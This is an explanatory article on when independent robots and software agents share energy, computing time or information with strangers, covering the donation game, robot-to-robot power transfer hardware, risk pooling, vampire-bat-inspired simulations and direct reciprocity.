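# Cooperation and Hospitality Between Independent Artificial Agents with Limited Resources

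## What does it mean for artificial agents to share with strangers?

An artificial agent is a robot or computer program that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal. Agents that work for different owners sometimes meet, on a pavement or over a network, and one may have battery charge, computing time or information that the other is short of. Roboticists, game theorists and builders of software agents have all studied these encounters, under different names.

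Singh and Pandey (2025), in *RoboComm*, describe a mobile robot whose battery runs low partway through a data-processing job. It finds an idle stationary robot with charge to spare. Suppose that the two come from different organisations, have no reason to trust each other, and are far from a charger. A delivery robot may well run low far from a charger because, as Singh and Pandey point out, a charging station on every corner would cost too much, and a second battery would add weight and so use up power faster. Unless the idle robot shares its charge, the first robot will soon reach deactivation, the state in which an agent's energy or budget has fallen to zero. Sharing would let the first robot finish its job but leave the idle robot with less charge for its own owner's next task.

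The two robots are independent agents, meaning that they have separate goals or owners and no shared reward. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, offer a useful test: an agent has an objective of its own if it can pursue that objective even when doing so conflicts with other agents or with the system around it. The objectives need not differ in content. A market full of traders who each seek their own profit passes the test. (A robot's "interest", in this kind of discussion, is shorthand for how well it does at the task or score its owner gave it. The word doesn't imply that the robot wants anything.)

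They are also strangers, since neither has dealt with the other before, though other agents may have dealt with them. In Singh and Pandey's design, each robot carries a digital credential and a shared ledger holds its credit score, so the idle robot can look up a machine it has never met. A newcomer is a stranger with no record that anyone in the population can consult. A robot fresh from the factory may have a valid credential and still be a newcomer, because the credential lists its maker and hardware but not how it has treated others.

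Battery charge and computing time are rival resources, because a host can't use what it gives to a stranger. Information is non-rival, so a robot can copy its map of nearby chargers to the stranger and still have the map. Sharing information can still have drawbacks for the robot that gives it away. Singh and Pandey note that whoever receives a robot's data can process it, and even sell it, without the producer's consent. A map may also be worth less to its first owner once a competitor has it.

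### What "hospitality" means for machines

"Hospitality" is not an established technical term in multi-agent research, the study of systems of interacting agents. The nearest standard term is pro-social behaviour. In *Engineering Pro-Sociality With Autonomous Agents*, Paiva, Santos and Santos (2018) use it for actions that benefit others at some sacrifice to the agent, including sharing resources, but the term covers help to familiar partners as well as strangers. Other papers come closer to hospitality but use different terms. *Beyond the high score* (2025) rates populations of agents on abilities that include "ProsocialNewcomers" and "Visitor", and *Evolution of cooperation in multi-agent systems with time-varying tags, multiple strategies* (2021) models the admission of outsiders as immigration with varying approval times.

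A working definition will do. Hospitality is admitting or helping a stranger at some cost, without a secured return.

Human hospitality is an old custom that varies widely. In *Theorizing Hospitality*, Lynch, Germann Molz and colleagues found no single definition across the disciplines that study it, though in the Greek and Roman tradition the host had a sacred obligation to protect the stranger as well as house him. In Homer's world, the host clothed and fed a stranger before asking his name. Joe Keohane, in an excerpt from *The Power of Strangers* (2021) on Big Think, explains the custom as a practical way to deal with strangers when there were no strong central institutions and a host had to weigh the threat against the opportunity. The idle robot is in much the same position, since it must also weigh threat against opportunity without a strong central institution to rely on.

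In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant treats hospitality as a limited right rather than as philanthropy. Locals may not treat a peaceful visitor as an enemy, but they may turn him away if doing so would not kill him. *Kant's Condition of Hospitality* reads this as a right of visit whose main use is to keep ordinary first contacts from turning hostile. The rule about admission applies fairly well to software, since a server can accept a connection without promising anything further. The exception for fatal refusals applies only loosely, because someone can usually recharge a robot whose battery has run out.

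Singh and Pandey, researchers at a company, propose a sensible system in which idle robots sell energy to robots that are running low. This is trade rather than hospitality because the return is secure. The robot that needs energy broadcasts a request with its identifier and credential, robots with enough energy reply, and it picks the one with the highest credit score. Energy then moves one unit at a time. For each unit, the receiver transfers credit (two points in the worked example), which the seller can later use for discounts on maintenance and upgrades. A seller that doesn't receive its points can stop after losing one unit.

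*Breaking hospitality apart* (Shryock, 2012) describes a similar contrast among the Balga Bedouin of Jordan, who told Shryock that true hospitality is not calculated. One of them complained that people now buy and sell everything without shame. Shryock compares their view with the philosopher Jacques Derrida's "absolute hospitality", which gives the stranger a place without asking for anything in return, or even for a name. The working definition is much less demanding. A host may check a credential first and may stand to gain if the guest repays it, but it has no guarantee of repayment. Lynch and colleagues suggest a continuum from commercial hospitality, through hospitality with ulterior motives and reciprocal hospitality, to genuinely altruistic hospitality. Everything past the commercial end can fit the working definition. Because the definition depends on what the host gives up and whether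 repayment is guaranteed, we can apply it without deciding whether a robot can have a generous motive.

Teamwork can look like hospitality from the outside. *AgentVerse* (2023) describes two language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the actions, working on a shared crafting task. One agent, Alice, suggests dropping her materials on the ground so that the other, Bob, can have them. The paper classes this as volunteering, but the two agents have the same goal, so the materials serve Alice's task as well in Bob's hands as in her own. Lee and colleagues make the same point about a software team with a planner, an executor and a reviewer. The three have different roles but serve one collective goal, and the team is the real unit of action. *Dynamic Power Distribution and Energy Management in a Reconfigurable Multi-Robotic Organism* (2012) describes a physical version,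 in which robot modules joined in one body pass energy among themselves. No module has an interest of its own to protect, so the remaining task is to minimise the energy lost in transit, which the paper measures as the energy that modules donate minus the energy that others accept.

Read literally, the definition would also include charity that ignores what the host gives up, so it should require the host to take that loss into account. Keohane's excerpt on Big Think describes what Bedouin tradition calls "the Arab madness", in which a person gives everything away to guests, and mentions a folk story about a man who gave a stranger his children because he had nothing more valuable. A robot that gives away the charge it needs to reach its own charger ends up stranded in place of the other robot, and if some energy is lost in the transfer, the pair has less than it started with.

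### The donation game and the case for refusing

Game theorists model the robots' meeting as a donation game, in which one agent, the donor, may incur a cost c to give another agent a larger benefit b. Pires (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, lists energy, time and money as forms the cost can take. If c = 1 and b = 2, the idle robot gives up charge that is worth 1 to it, but the same charge is worth 2 to the robot that is about to stop, because that robot has almost none left. Together, the pair gains b − c = 1.

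The donor, however, goes from 0 to −1. If those numbers include everything that affects its interest, it does better to refuse. Pires concludes more generally that because the donor always loses c, the rational choice is to refuse, even when b is larger than c.

Only one robot has a choice in that version. In the next, each robot has something the other lacks, such as spare charge for one and spare processor time for the other. Both decide at the same time whether to give, without seeing the other's choice. With each gift, the giver again loses 1 and the receiver gains 2.

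| First agent | Second agent | Payoffs (first, second) | The same with 1 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives | gives | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| gives | refuses | −1 and 2 | 0 and 3 |
| refuses | gives | 2 and −1 | 3 and 0 |
| refuses | refuses | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Adding 1 to every payoff removes the negative numbers without changing how the payoffs compare. The last column is the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher designed at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates it with two robbers, Tanya and Cinque, in separate cells. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. Staying silent corresponds to giving, and confessing corresponds to refusing.

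In the table, if the second agent gives, the first gets 2 by giving and 3 by refusing. If the second agent refuses, the first gets 0 by giving and 1 by refusing. Refusing is better by 1 either way, because it saves the cost c. The first agent therefore doesn't need to predict what the second will do, and the same is true of the second. Both refuse and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 2 each by giving. A promise to give doesn't help by itself, because an agent whose partner keeps its promise still gets 3 by breaking its own. The agent that breaks its promise would then be a free rider, meaning an agent that takes help and gives none.

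The argument holds for any b larger than c, with c above zero, because the four possible payoffs before the addition are always, from best to worst, b, b − c, 0 and −c. A smaller c does weaken the temptation to refuse, though. If the gift is a copy of a map and c is 0.01, refusing still gives the higher payoff, but only by 0.01.

The reasoning is valid, so any objection must be to its assumptions. The first is that the payoffs are complete. Suppose an owner programs its robot to count each unit of benefit to a stranger as w units of benefit to itself. Giving then changes the robot's score by wb − c, which is 2w − 1 with the numbers above and is positive when w is greater than one half. At w = 1 the robot counts the stranger's benefit exactly like its own, as a team with a shared reward does, and the dilemma disappears. But this only moves the problem to the owner, who needs a reason to build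 a robot that uses the owner's charge to help other people's robots. The second assumption is that the meeting has no later consequences. If the two robots may meet again, or if others can learn how each of them behaved, a robot that refuses may later lose more than the 1 unit it saves now.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof of this sort shows what follows for every agent that fits a set of payoffs, but not whether real agents fit them. People are often generous to strangers they meet by chance, although game-theoretic analyses typically conclude that they should refuse. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2013) brought theory and observation closer together by adding a single fact about the environment, which suggests that analyses without such facts can be fragile. Simulations can show which behaviour spreads among many agents over more meetings than anyone could work out on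 paper, but only under rules that the researcher chose. *Evolution of cooperation in multi-agent systems with time-varying tags, multiple strategies*, for instance, finds an optimal approval time for outsiders, but this is known to hold only in its model until somebody checks it elsewhere. Trials with real robots can settle physical questions, such as how much of the charge arrives, but when one laboratory has programmed both machines, they reveal little about why a robot with a different owner would give. Experiments with language-model agents show what a particular model does under particular instructions, and the instructions may explain much of the behaviour. In one experiment in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), a newcomer joins a fishing village with a prompt that tells it to make money and not to care whether any fish are left. Total gain averaged 81.0, against 108.8 without the newcomer,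 which measures the damage a selfish arrival can do but is no evidence that arrivals tend to be selfish. A prompt in *You Only Align Once* (2026) instead tells agents that others' suffering matters to them and that it is better to be taken advantage of than to exploit, so generosity under that prompt is a result about the model and the prompt together. Observing agents outside experiments has a similar problem. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Lee and colleagues found it difficult to tell from the public traces how much came from the agents' own decisions and how much from their users' prompting.

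## How can one machine give another power, and when is the transfer worth making?

The donation game takes the cost c and the benefit b as given, but for two robots both depend on the hardware. If a donor sends 2 units of charge and only 1 arrives, the transfer efficiency, which is the share that arrives, is one half. The donor loses 2 units, and the receiver has to get its whole benefit from 1. The robots also use energy to reach each other and do little useful work while connected.

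Roboticists call the transfer of energy between robots trophallaxis, the biologists' word for the exchange of food between members of an insect colony. A robot can hand over a battery, pass current through electrical contacts, or send power wirelessly.

### Handing over a battery

Ngo and Schiøler built a robot called the CISSbot, described in *Randomized Robot Trophallaxis* (2008). It is 15 cm square and carries eight battery boxes. To exchange a battery, two CISSbots line up side by side and use infrared signals to agree on which box the battery will leave and which it will enter. A small motor then turns a screw that pushes the battery across. A rectifier in the receiving robot corrects the polarity if the battery arrives the wrong way round.

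The push takes 5.7 seconds and, according to Ngo and Schiøler, 0.7 joules, though the voltage and current they give work out to about 2.3 joules over that time. If one of their small batteries can supply 250 milliamps for an hour at about 3 volts, it stores roughly 2,700 joules, so by either figure the exchange uses less than 0.1% of the battery's energy.

Nearly all the effort comes before the push, when the robots have to find each other, drive into alignment along lines on the floor and negotiate over the boxes. Ngo and Schiøler wrote that the control software still needed work before more exchanges would succeed, and that stray infrared signals sometimes made the robots misbehave. They give no success rate. The method also requires both robots to use the same battery and the same kind of box, and strangers from different makers probably won't. The receiver has to take the battery in whatever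 condition it is in, so a donor could hand over a worn one.

### Connecting two supercapacitors

A supercapacitor stores electric charge without the slow chemistry of a battery, so it can take in and release large currents. *CapBot*, by Liu, Deferme and colleagues, describes a 285-gram robot that runs on two supercapacitors. A mains charger fills them in 16 seconds, and the robot can then drive for 51 minutes at its top speed of 0.73 km/h.

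To share power, one CapBot drives up to another until the spring contacts on their bumpers touch. Software then closes a switch, which lets current flow from the robot with the higher voltage to the one with the lower. The two voltages get 80% of the way to equal in 12.5 to 15.5 seconds and become equal in about 80 seconds. Liu and colleagues contrast this with the Evo-bot, an earlier battery-powered robot that took more than two hours to give another robot enough charge for 30 minutes of operation.

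The speed has a drawback. Liu and colleagues measured how many minutes of driving at top speed the donor lost and the recipient gained. The last column shows the gain divided by the loss.

| Voltages before the transfer | Donor loses | Recipient gains | Gain as a share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 V and 0 V | 36 minutes | 12 minutes | 33% |
| 3 V and 1.5 V | 22 minutes | 18 minutes | 82% |
| 1.5 V and 0 V | 9 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 20% |

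The first row follows from the formula for the energy in a capacitor, E = ½CV², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. The CapBot has a capacitance of 240 farads, so at 3 volts it holds 1,080 joules. When it connects to an identical robot with no charge, the charge spreads evenly and both end at 1.5 volts. Halving the voltage quarters the energy, so each robot now holds 270 joules. The donor has lost 810 joules, the recipient has gained 270, and the other 540 have turned into heat. The efficiency is one third, which matches the ratio of 12 to 36 minutes.

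For two equal capacitors at voltages V₁ and V₂, where V₁ is higher, the same calculation gives an efficiency of (V₁ + 3V₂) / (3V₁ + V₂). This is one third when the recipient is empty and approaches 1 as the two voltages get closer. For the second row it predicts 71%, below the measured 82%. The efficiency in the third row is below one third because a CapBot is unreliable below 0.6 volts, and the first part of the energy an empty robot receives only raises it to that level.

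Liu and colleagues describe the transfer as less than 50% efficient and call this fundamental to charging one capacitor from another. This is true when the recipient is empty but, as their second row shows, not in general. A CapBot should therefore ask for charge early. If it waits until it is empty, the donor gives up three minutes of driving for every minute the recipient gains. If it asks at 1.5 volts, when it still has a quarter of its energy, the donor gives up about 1.2 minutes for each minute gained. Reviving an empty robot may still be worthwhile if twelve minutes of driving are enough for it to reach a charger and the donor has no pressing use for the 36 it gives up.

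### Sending power wirelessly

Wireless transfer needs no matching boxes or bumpers, so it suits devices that meet at random. In the usual model, used in *Energy-aware tree network formation among computationally weak nodes* (2018), one device sends an amount of energy x, a fraction β of it is lost on the way, and the other device receives (1 − β)x. The fraction can differ between meetings, and the devices generally don't know it in advance. *Heterogeneity-aware P2P Wireless Energy Transfer for Balanced Energy Distribution* (2022) assumes a β of 0.2 in its simulations, an efficiency of 80%, but real hardware could do better or worse. The time a transfer takes depends on the charging rate, which the same simulations calculate separately for each pair of devices.

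Much of this research aims at energy balance, where all the devices in a network hold about the same charge, or charge in proportion to their priority. *Wireless Crowd Charging with Battery Aging Mitigation* (2022) reviews protocols for reaching it, which trade off how even the charge is, how quickly the network reaches balance and how much energy remains. It also mentions work on how many times people could skip plugging in their devices by drawing power from other users' devices nearby.

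Equalizing the energy of two devices can be a poor reason for a transfer. Suppose one device has 60 units of energy, another has 40, and a fifth of whatever they send is lost. To equalize them, the first sends about 11.1 units, which leaves each with about 48.9 and loses about 2.2. If each device needed only 10 units to get through the day, neither was at risk of running out, and the transfer only wasted energy.

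### Robots that stay connected

Permanently joined modules can share power without first having to meet. EPFL's *Resource-sharing boosts robotic resilience* reports a 2026 experiment with the Mori3, a robot made of four triangular modules. The researchers cut off the central module's battery power, wireless communication and sensing. Its neighbours supplied all three, and the robot walked to a barrier and passed underneath it.

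Jamie Paik, who led the work, says that sharing only one or two of the resources was not enough, because reliability still fell as the number of modules grew. To see why, suppose every module needs all three resources, and each resource in each module independently has a 10% chance of failing. Without sharing, the probability that four modules all work is 0.9¹², or 28%. If they share power, and one working battery can supply every module, power almost never fails, but the other two resources must still work in all four modules, so the probability is 43%. With eight modules, it falls to 19%. When the modules share all three resources, the probability is above 99% for four modules and higher still for eight.

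The modules of one Mori3 work as a team, but the same calculation applies to independent agents. Extra charge doesn't help a robot that has stopped because of a broken sensor, so a donor should know what has failed before it gives power to a stranger. EPFL mentions swarms that dock to exchange energy and information as possible future work.

### The cost of meeting

When the robots are apart, the calculation has to include the energy used for travel. If the donor uses t units to travel and sends x units with an efficiency of η, the receiver gets ηx and the donor loses x + t, so the effective efficiency is ηx / (x + t). A wireless transfer of 1 unit at 80% has an effective efficiency of 67% if the donor uses 0.2 units on the trip, and 40% if it uses 1 unit. Travel reduces the efficiency of larger transfers less, because the trip uses the same amount of energy however much the donor gives.

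*A Comparative Study of Energy Replenishment Strategies for Robot Swarms* (Miyauchi, Talamali and Groß, 2024) compares two ways of recharging working robots in simulation. Six workers had a job at one end of an arena 1.6 metres square, and the charging base was at the other end. Under one strategy, the workers returned to the base whenever they ran low. Under the other, extra robots that took no part in the job carried energy from the base to a strip beside the work area, where the workers could recharge. The researchers ran each set-up 50 times, for ten simulated minutes each time.

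Workers that commuted completed 24,943 units of work. With six mobile chargers, each able to hold twice as much energy as a worker, they completed 29,304 units, or 17% more. The group used about 16% more energy, and the share that went into work rose only from 68% to 69%. That share was 73% when each charger could hold six times as much as a worker, but 60% when it could hold only as much as a worker, because a small charger uses a large part of its load on the journey.

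The comparison favors delivery in one respect, since the second strategy had twice as many robots. Miyauchi and colleagues note that turning an existing worker into a charger never increases the amount of work done and typically reduces it. The case for delivery therefore depends on chargers being cheaper than workers, for instance because they don't need expensive tools. Delivery also became less attractive when working used less energy than moving, and when charging was slow, since every unit of energy has to go into a battery twice.

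Having a single mobile charger was worse than having none. About three of the six workers ran out of energy while waiting for it, because it could serve only one at a time, whereas none ran out when they all commuted. Robohub describes a similar difficulty for teams in which some robots explore and others form a supply chain behind them. The explorers have to agree on which of them may recharge, and where.

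The workers got less done as transfer losses rose to 40%, then more at 50%, and less again from 60%. At 50%, a charger had just enough energy to fill one worker before it went home. At 40%, it had some left over and began to fill a second worker, but had to break off too soon for the visit to be useful. A donor may therefore do better not to start a transfer it can't finish.

### When two agents pool their luck

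Often the receiver is short of energy today and the donor will be short tomorrow, so an arrangement to share can help both. In this arrangement, called risk pooling, agents share what they find so that one agent's good luck covers another's bad luck.

Suppose two agents each need 1 unit of energy a day. Each has a 70% chance of finding 2.5 units on a given day and otherwise finds nothing. Neither can store energy overnight, and an agent that gets less than 1 unit in a day is permanently deactivated. Each finds 1.75 units a day on average, which is more than it needs, but without a transfer it is deactivated the first day it finds nothing.

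Alone, an agent survives a day with probability 0.7 and ten days with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The probability that both last ten days without sharing is 0.7²⁰, less than one in a thousand. If they share, both survive any day on which either finds energy, because they then have at least 2.5 units and need 2 between them. If their luck is independent, neither finds energy on a given day with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Both therefore survive a day with probability 0.91 and ten days with probability 0.91¹⁰, or about 39%.

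Whether a transfer is worth making depends on how much of the energy arrives. An agent that finds 2.5 units keeps 1 and has 1.5 to give. The other needs 1, so the transfer efficiency must be at least 1/1.5, or two thirds. At 80%, the donor can send 1.25 units and have 0.25 left for the journey. At 60%, only 0.9 units arrive even if the donor sends all 1.5, and the receiver is deactivated anyway. Above two thirds, extra efficiency makes no difference to the pair's survival, because the receiver can't store a surplus. By the formula above, two CapBots would meet the two-thirds requirement only if the recipient still had at least about 43% of the donor's voltage.

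The gain also depends on the agents failing on different days. If they always fail together, as two solar-powered robots on the same street might, neither can help the other, and the probability of lasting ten days goes back to 3%. If their failures have a correlation coefficient of 0.5, both fail on 19.5% of days, and the probability is about 11%. If they never fail on the same day, they always survive. The best partner for pooling risk is therefore one in different circumstances. This is an argument for dealing with strangers from elsewhere, though the effort of reaching them may outweigh the benefit.

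Larger pools do better in general, but not at every step. The table assumes independent luck and no transfer losses.

| Agents in the pool | Finders needed to keep everyone running | Probability that all survive one day | Probability that all survive ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 3% |
| 2 | 1 | 91% | 39% |
| 3 | 2 | 78% | 9% |
| 4 | 2 | 92% | 42% |
| 10 | 4 | 99% | 90% |

Three agents do worse than two because one find of 2.5 units can't cover a need of 3. On a day with only one find, an equal split gives each agent 0.83 units and deactivates all three. If two agents get 1 unit each and the third gets nothing, two survive. Similarly, if two agents each need 1 unit and have only 1 between them, splitting it deactivates both, but giving it all to one keeps that one active. Equal sharing is the worst possible rule when the total is too small and a partial ration is worth nothing,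 so the agents need another way to decide who gets the energy.

Transfer losses also have a more gradual effect in a larger pool. At 80% efficiency, ten agents need five finders instead of four, and the probability that everyone lasts ten days falls from 90% to about 62%. The same losses would leave the pair's probability at 39%.

This example depends heavily on the ban on storage. Without storage, the donor gives up only energy it could never have used, so c is zero and there is hardly a dilemma. The ban also rules out the obvious alternative to a partner, a bigger battery. If a lone agent has a battery of unlimited size that starts empty, its probability of lasting ten days rises from 3% to about 62%, which is higher than the pair's probability without storage. Most of the remaining risk falls in the first three days, before the agent has built up a reserve. Risk pooling is worth most to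 agents whose reserves are small compared with the runs of bad luck they face. When agents can store their surplus, a donor gives up energy it could have used later, so it needs a reason to give.

### Asking only when in need

Need-based transfer is a rule that gets most of the benefit of pooling with few transfers. An agent asks for help only when its reserves fall below a threshold, and it asks only for what it lacks. The other agent gives if it can do so without falling below its own threshold. The gift creates no debt, unlike a sale of energy for credit points. Anthropologists use the term for a custom among Maasai herders in East Africa, who ask a partner for livestock when they are in need.

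Ngo and Schiøler used thresholds of this kind in their simulations. Each robot could hold 800 units of energy and headed for the charging station when it had fewer than 200. If it fell below 100 and judged that it couldn't reach the station, it stopped and waited for another robot to bring it 100 units. A robot could give 100 units only if it had more than 500. This kept donors from stranding themselves, because they had more than 400 units left, over twice the recharging threshold.

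A need-based rule avoids losing energy on pointless transfers, such as the one between the devices with 60 and 40 units, but help may come too late. The threshold has to cover the energy an agent will use while it waits and the energy it needs for the meeting itself. If a robot uses 1 unit a minute, may have to wait 15 minutes and needs 5 units to line up with the donor, it should ask when it still has 20. The workers that ran out of energy in the queue for a single mobile charger had asked too late, given how long they had to wait. For CapBots, a high threshold also avoids transfers to nearly empty robots, which waste a lot of energy.

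The rule also relies on honest requests, because a donor usually can't see how much charge a stranger has left. CapBots have some built-in protection that a battery exchange lacks, since current flows only towards the lower voltage and stops when the voltages are equal. A fully charged CapBot that claims to be desperate gets nothing from a donor with the same charge.

### Simulations of robots that share

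Many simulations of energy sharing are based on the common vampire bat. A bat dies after about three days without feeding, but bats that have fed bring up blood for hungry roost-mates, including unrelated ones. In *Energy sharing for swarms modeled on the common vampire bat*, Witkowski (2007) applied this behavior to robots that gather fuel from their surroundings. He compared groups that shared with groups that did not, and varied the group size, the number of members that depended on others for energy and the number that refused to share. Sharing substantially benefited the group when, as in the worked example, robots found fuel unevenly and no individual could count on finding enough to survive.

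Ngo and Schiøler's small simulations from the following year show that sharing can't replace a source of new energy. The researchers first ran five robots for 2,000 steps with a charging station and no sharing. The robots returned to the station between three and seven times each, and survived when the area was small. In a larger area, some ran out of energy on the way back. Next, the researchers removed the station and let the five robots share. All of them eventually died because no new energy was coming in. Robot C gave a battery to E, which used energy faster than any of the others. E then survived as long as any robot in the group, and C died first, although it used less energy than two of the robots that outlived it.

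Six robots that had a station and could share energy all survived 2,000 steps. They made 28 trips to the station and exchanged seven batteries. One robot, D, received energy from F at step 278, reached the station at step 405, and gave energy to E at step 612. E gave energy back to D at steps 758 and 889. Ngo and Schiøler concluded that a station supplies energy in the long term while sharing covers short-term gaps. That seems right, but the evidence is thin because they describe single runs, and the group with both had six robots instead of five, so the comparison isn't controlled. Their mathematical model also supports the conclusion. When robots exchanged energy more often, charge spread from the station to robots far from it, and the expected death rate fell sharply.

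*By-product group benefits of non-kin resource-sharing in vampire bats* (Donepudi and Ramaswamy, 2018) reports a better-controlled comparison, though with simulated bats instead of robots. A bat that found food ended the day with three units, and it lost one unit each day it found none. A bat down to its last unit received one from a randomly chosen bat that had at least three. The transfer was therefore based on need, with one threshold for the recipient and another for the donor. The total food supply was fixed, and the bats bred once a year.

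Over twelve runs, the population that shared food settled at an average of 417 bats, compared with 277 for the one that didn't. The sharing bats gathered about 11% more food in total and needed about a quarter less per head. The average age at death was statistically similar in both populations, because the bats that sharing saved went on to breed and compete for the same food. Robots don't breed, so in a robot group the benefit might well be fewer deactivations instead of a larger population, but Donepudi and Ramaswamy didn't test that.

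They also varied the probability that each act of sharing took place, and found substantial benefits only when it was above about 60%. When they let the bats store more food, up to twelve units, the advantage of sharing first rose and then fell, which fits the earlier point that a large reserve can replace a partner. Even with small reserves, emergencies may be rare. A bat that fails to feed on one night in ten will go 1,110 days on average before it fails three times in a row, so it may need only a few donations in its life, each of which can save it.

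The best rule for sharing energy depends on what the owner of a robot group wants, which isn't always survival. Zhao and Rossiter (2021), in *Cannibalism, altruism and trophallaxis strategies among self-sustainable swarm robots*, simulated robots that explored a 101-by-101 grid and ate organic matter they found there. They ran the simulation 1,000 times under each of three rules. Under "trophallaxis", a robot with more energy gave some to one that had lost half of its own, until both had the same amount. Under "altruism", the robot with less energy gave to the one with more and kept only enough to get home. Under "cannibalism", the robot with more energy took all of the other's and left it dead.

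Robots that shared equally finished the same task in about 10% less time than the others, but they stayed close to their base because none of them built up enough energy for a long trip. Altruism increased the area explored by 10% to 15% without losing any robots, and cannibalism increased it by 20% to 30%. All of these rules assume that no energy is lost in a transfer, so they perform better here than they would on real hardware. For independent agents, the more basic problem is that "altruism" here moves energy away from the robot that has less. This makes sense when one owner wants a map and doesn't mind which robot draws it, but if the robots had different owners, the owner of the poorer one would only lose by the transfer.

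*Social Behavior Based Collaborative Self-Organization in Multi-Robot Systems* reports an even larger effect for simulated convoys, which travelled more than four times as far without losing a robot. The robots shared energy and took turns in the middle of the group, where a robot uses the least energy, so the figure doesn't show how much sharing alone contributed.

The choice of partner also matters. Vampire bats build relationships through grooming, and Kano, Kawamura and colleagues (2024) simulated a network in which grooming and food sharing influence each other in *Designing Decentralized Systems with High Survivability Inspired by Altruistic Social Interactions*. They tested steady, periodic and irregular food supplies and found that the best rule for updating relationships depended on the supply. A designer who knows how often the robots will run short of power, and whether they will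 run short at the same time, can therefore choose a better sharing rule than one copied from the bats.

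## Why would a self-interested agent help a stranger?

An agent that can store its spare energy loses something when it gives, so a self-interested one gives only if it expects a return. It may expect one because others can see its record, because a contract binds the stranger, or because the two belong to the same family or group. The simplest reason, which requires none of these conditions, is that the stranger may be able to help later.

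### Direct reciprocity

Direct reciprocity means helping an agent because it may help in return later. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes the basic model, in which two agents play the donation game for many rounds and both can give in each round. Suppose they meet again with probability w after each round, and each agent gives until the other refuses, then never gives to it again.

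If both keep giving, each gains b − c per round. They meet 1/(1 − w) times on average, so each can expect (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. An agent that refuses at the first meeting gets b and pays nothing, but it never receives anything again. Giving is therefore better when

(b − c)/(1 − w) > b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c > b − wb, which simplifies to w > c/b. The probability of another meeting has to be greater than the cost divided by the benefit.

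With c = 1 and b = 3, the probability of meeting again must exceed one third. If it is one half, the agents meet twice on average, and an agent that gives can expect to gain 4, compared with 3 for one that refuses. If it is one quarter, giving yields about 2.7 and refusing still yields 3. Transfer losses raise the threshold. If a fifth of the charge is lost in transfer, b falls from 3 to 2.4, and the agents need about a 42% chance of meeting again. Copying a map takes so few resources that almost any chance is enough. With c = 0.01 and b = 2, the chance only has to exceed 0.5%.

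In this model both agents have something to give at every meeting. A robot that receives charge today may have none to spare when its helper runs low, so for real robots w should be the chance of another meeting at which the stranger can repay. Helping also depends on the agents not knowing which meeting will be their last. If both know that their owners will withdraw them after ten meetings, neither loses anything by refusing at the tenth. Since both will refuse at the tenth whatever happens, neither loses anything by refusing at the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting.

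Finally, the condition w > c/b makes mutual giving stable only once both agents are giving. If the stranger refuses everyone, an agent that keeps giving to it loses c each time. An agent can find this out fairly quickly. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* describes an artificial player, the Bayesian Reciprocator, that updates its beliefs about whether a partner is selfish, altruistic or another Bayesian Reciprocator. It often identified selfish players after a few interactions. But an agent has no such evidence at the first meeting, so its first gift to a stranger always risks losing c for nothing in return.

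### When the agent may never see the stranger again

A delivery robot can't usually tell whether the machine beside it works on the same street or is passing through. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, studied this problem to explain why people give money to anonymous strangers in one-off laboratory games. They argue that an agent can lose much more by refusing a future partner, which may forfeit a whole series of exchanges, than by helping a passer-by, which loses only one gift.

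Suppose that helping a stranger uses 1 unit of resources and, if the two agents meet again, secures future cooperation worth 8 units. With c = 1 and b = 3, a relationship averaging five meetings provides this much, because each of the four later meetings brings a net gain of 2. If the chance of meeting again is p, the expected return from helping is 8p, so a self-interested agent should help when p is above 1/8, even if it is 80% sure it will never see the stranger again.

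Delton and colleagues tested the argument on populations of 500 simulated agents. In each generation the agents formed pairs, some of which met once and others repeatedly. Each agent saw an imperfect cue and used it to calculate whether its pair was more likely to meet once or repeatedly. It then either never helped or played tit for tat, which means helping at the first meeting and afterwards copying the partner's last move. Agents with higher payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their parent's probability of helping when a pair seemed likely to meet only once. In the first generation this probability was close to zero.

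The table shows what happened after 10,000 generations when b was 3, c was 1 and half of the pairs met only once. The third column gives the result of the one-in-eight calculation for each case.

| Average meetings in a repeated pair | Chance that an apparent one-off would repeat | Chance needed for helping to pay | How often agents helped in apparent one-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 12.5% | 87% |
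| 10 | 16% | 5.6% | 96% |
| 10 | 7% | 5.6% | 47% |

Helping evolved most weakly in the last row, where it was only just worthwhile. In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but they could evolve to need more or less evidence before believing a meeting would repeat. They ended up helping in about 60% of meetings that were in fact one-off and refusing in only 1% of repeated ones.

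The result held even when agents accidentally refused to help 5% of the time and their partners never forgave them, although agents helped substantially less if 90% of meetings were one-offs. Helping mostly failed to evolve where repeated meetings were too short or the benefits too small for reciprocity to work.

### How the mix of partners changes the answer

The one-in-eight threshold holds only if every future partner gives too. If only half of them do, the expected value of future cooperation falls from 8 to 4, and the threshold doubles to one in four. If fewer than one in eight do, the agent can expect to lose by helping, even when another meeting is certain.

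A partner's response to a refusal also matters. Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, points out that an agent in the original model that refused at the first meeting had to refuse forever, so one mistake ended any chance of cooperation with that partner. He repeated the simulations with a rule that refuses once and gives from then on. An agent following this rule saves 1 at the first meeting. If there is a second meeting, its tit-for-tat partner refuses once in return, so the agent loses 3, and then the two cooperate. When relationships last five meetings on average, there is a second meeting 80% of the time, so the expected loss from wrongly refusing a future partner is 2.4 instead of 8, and the threshold rises from 12.5% to 42%.

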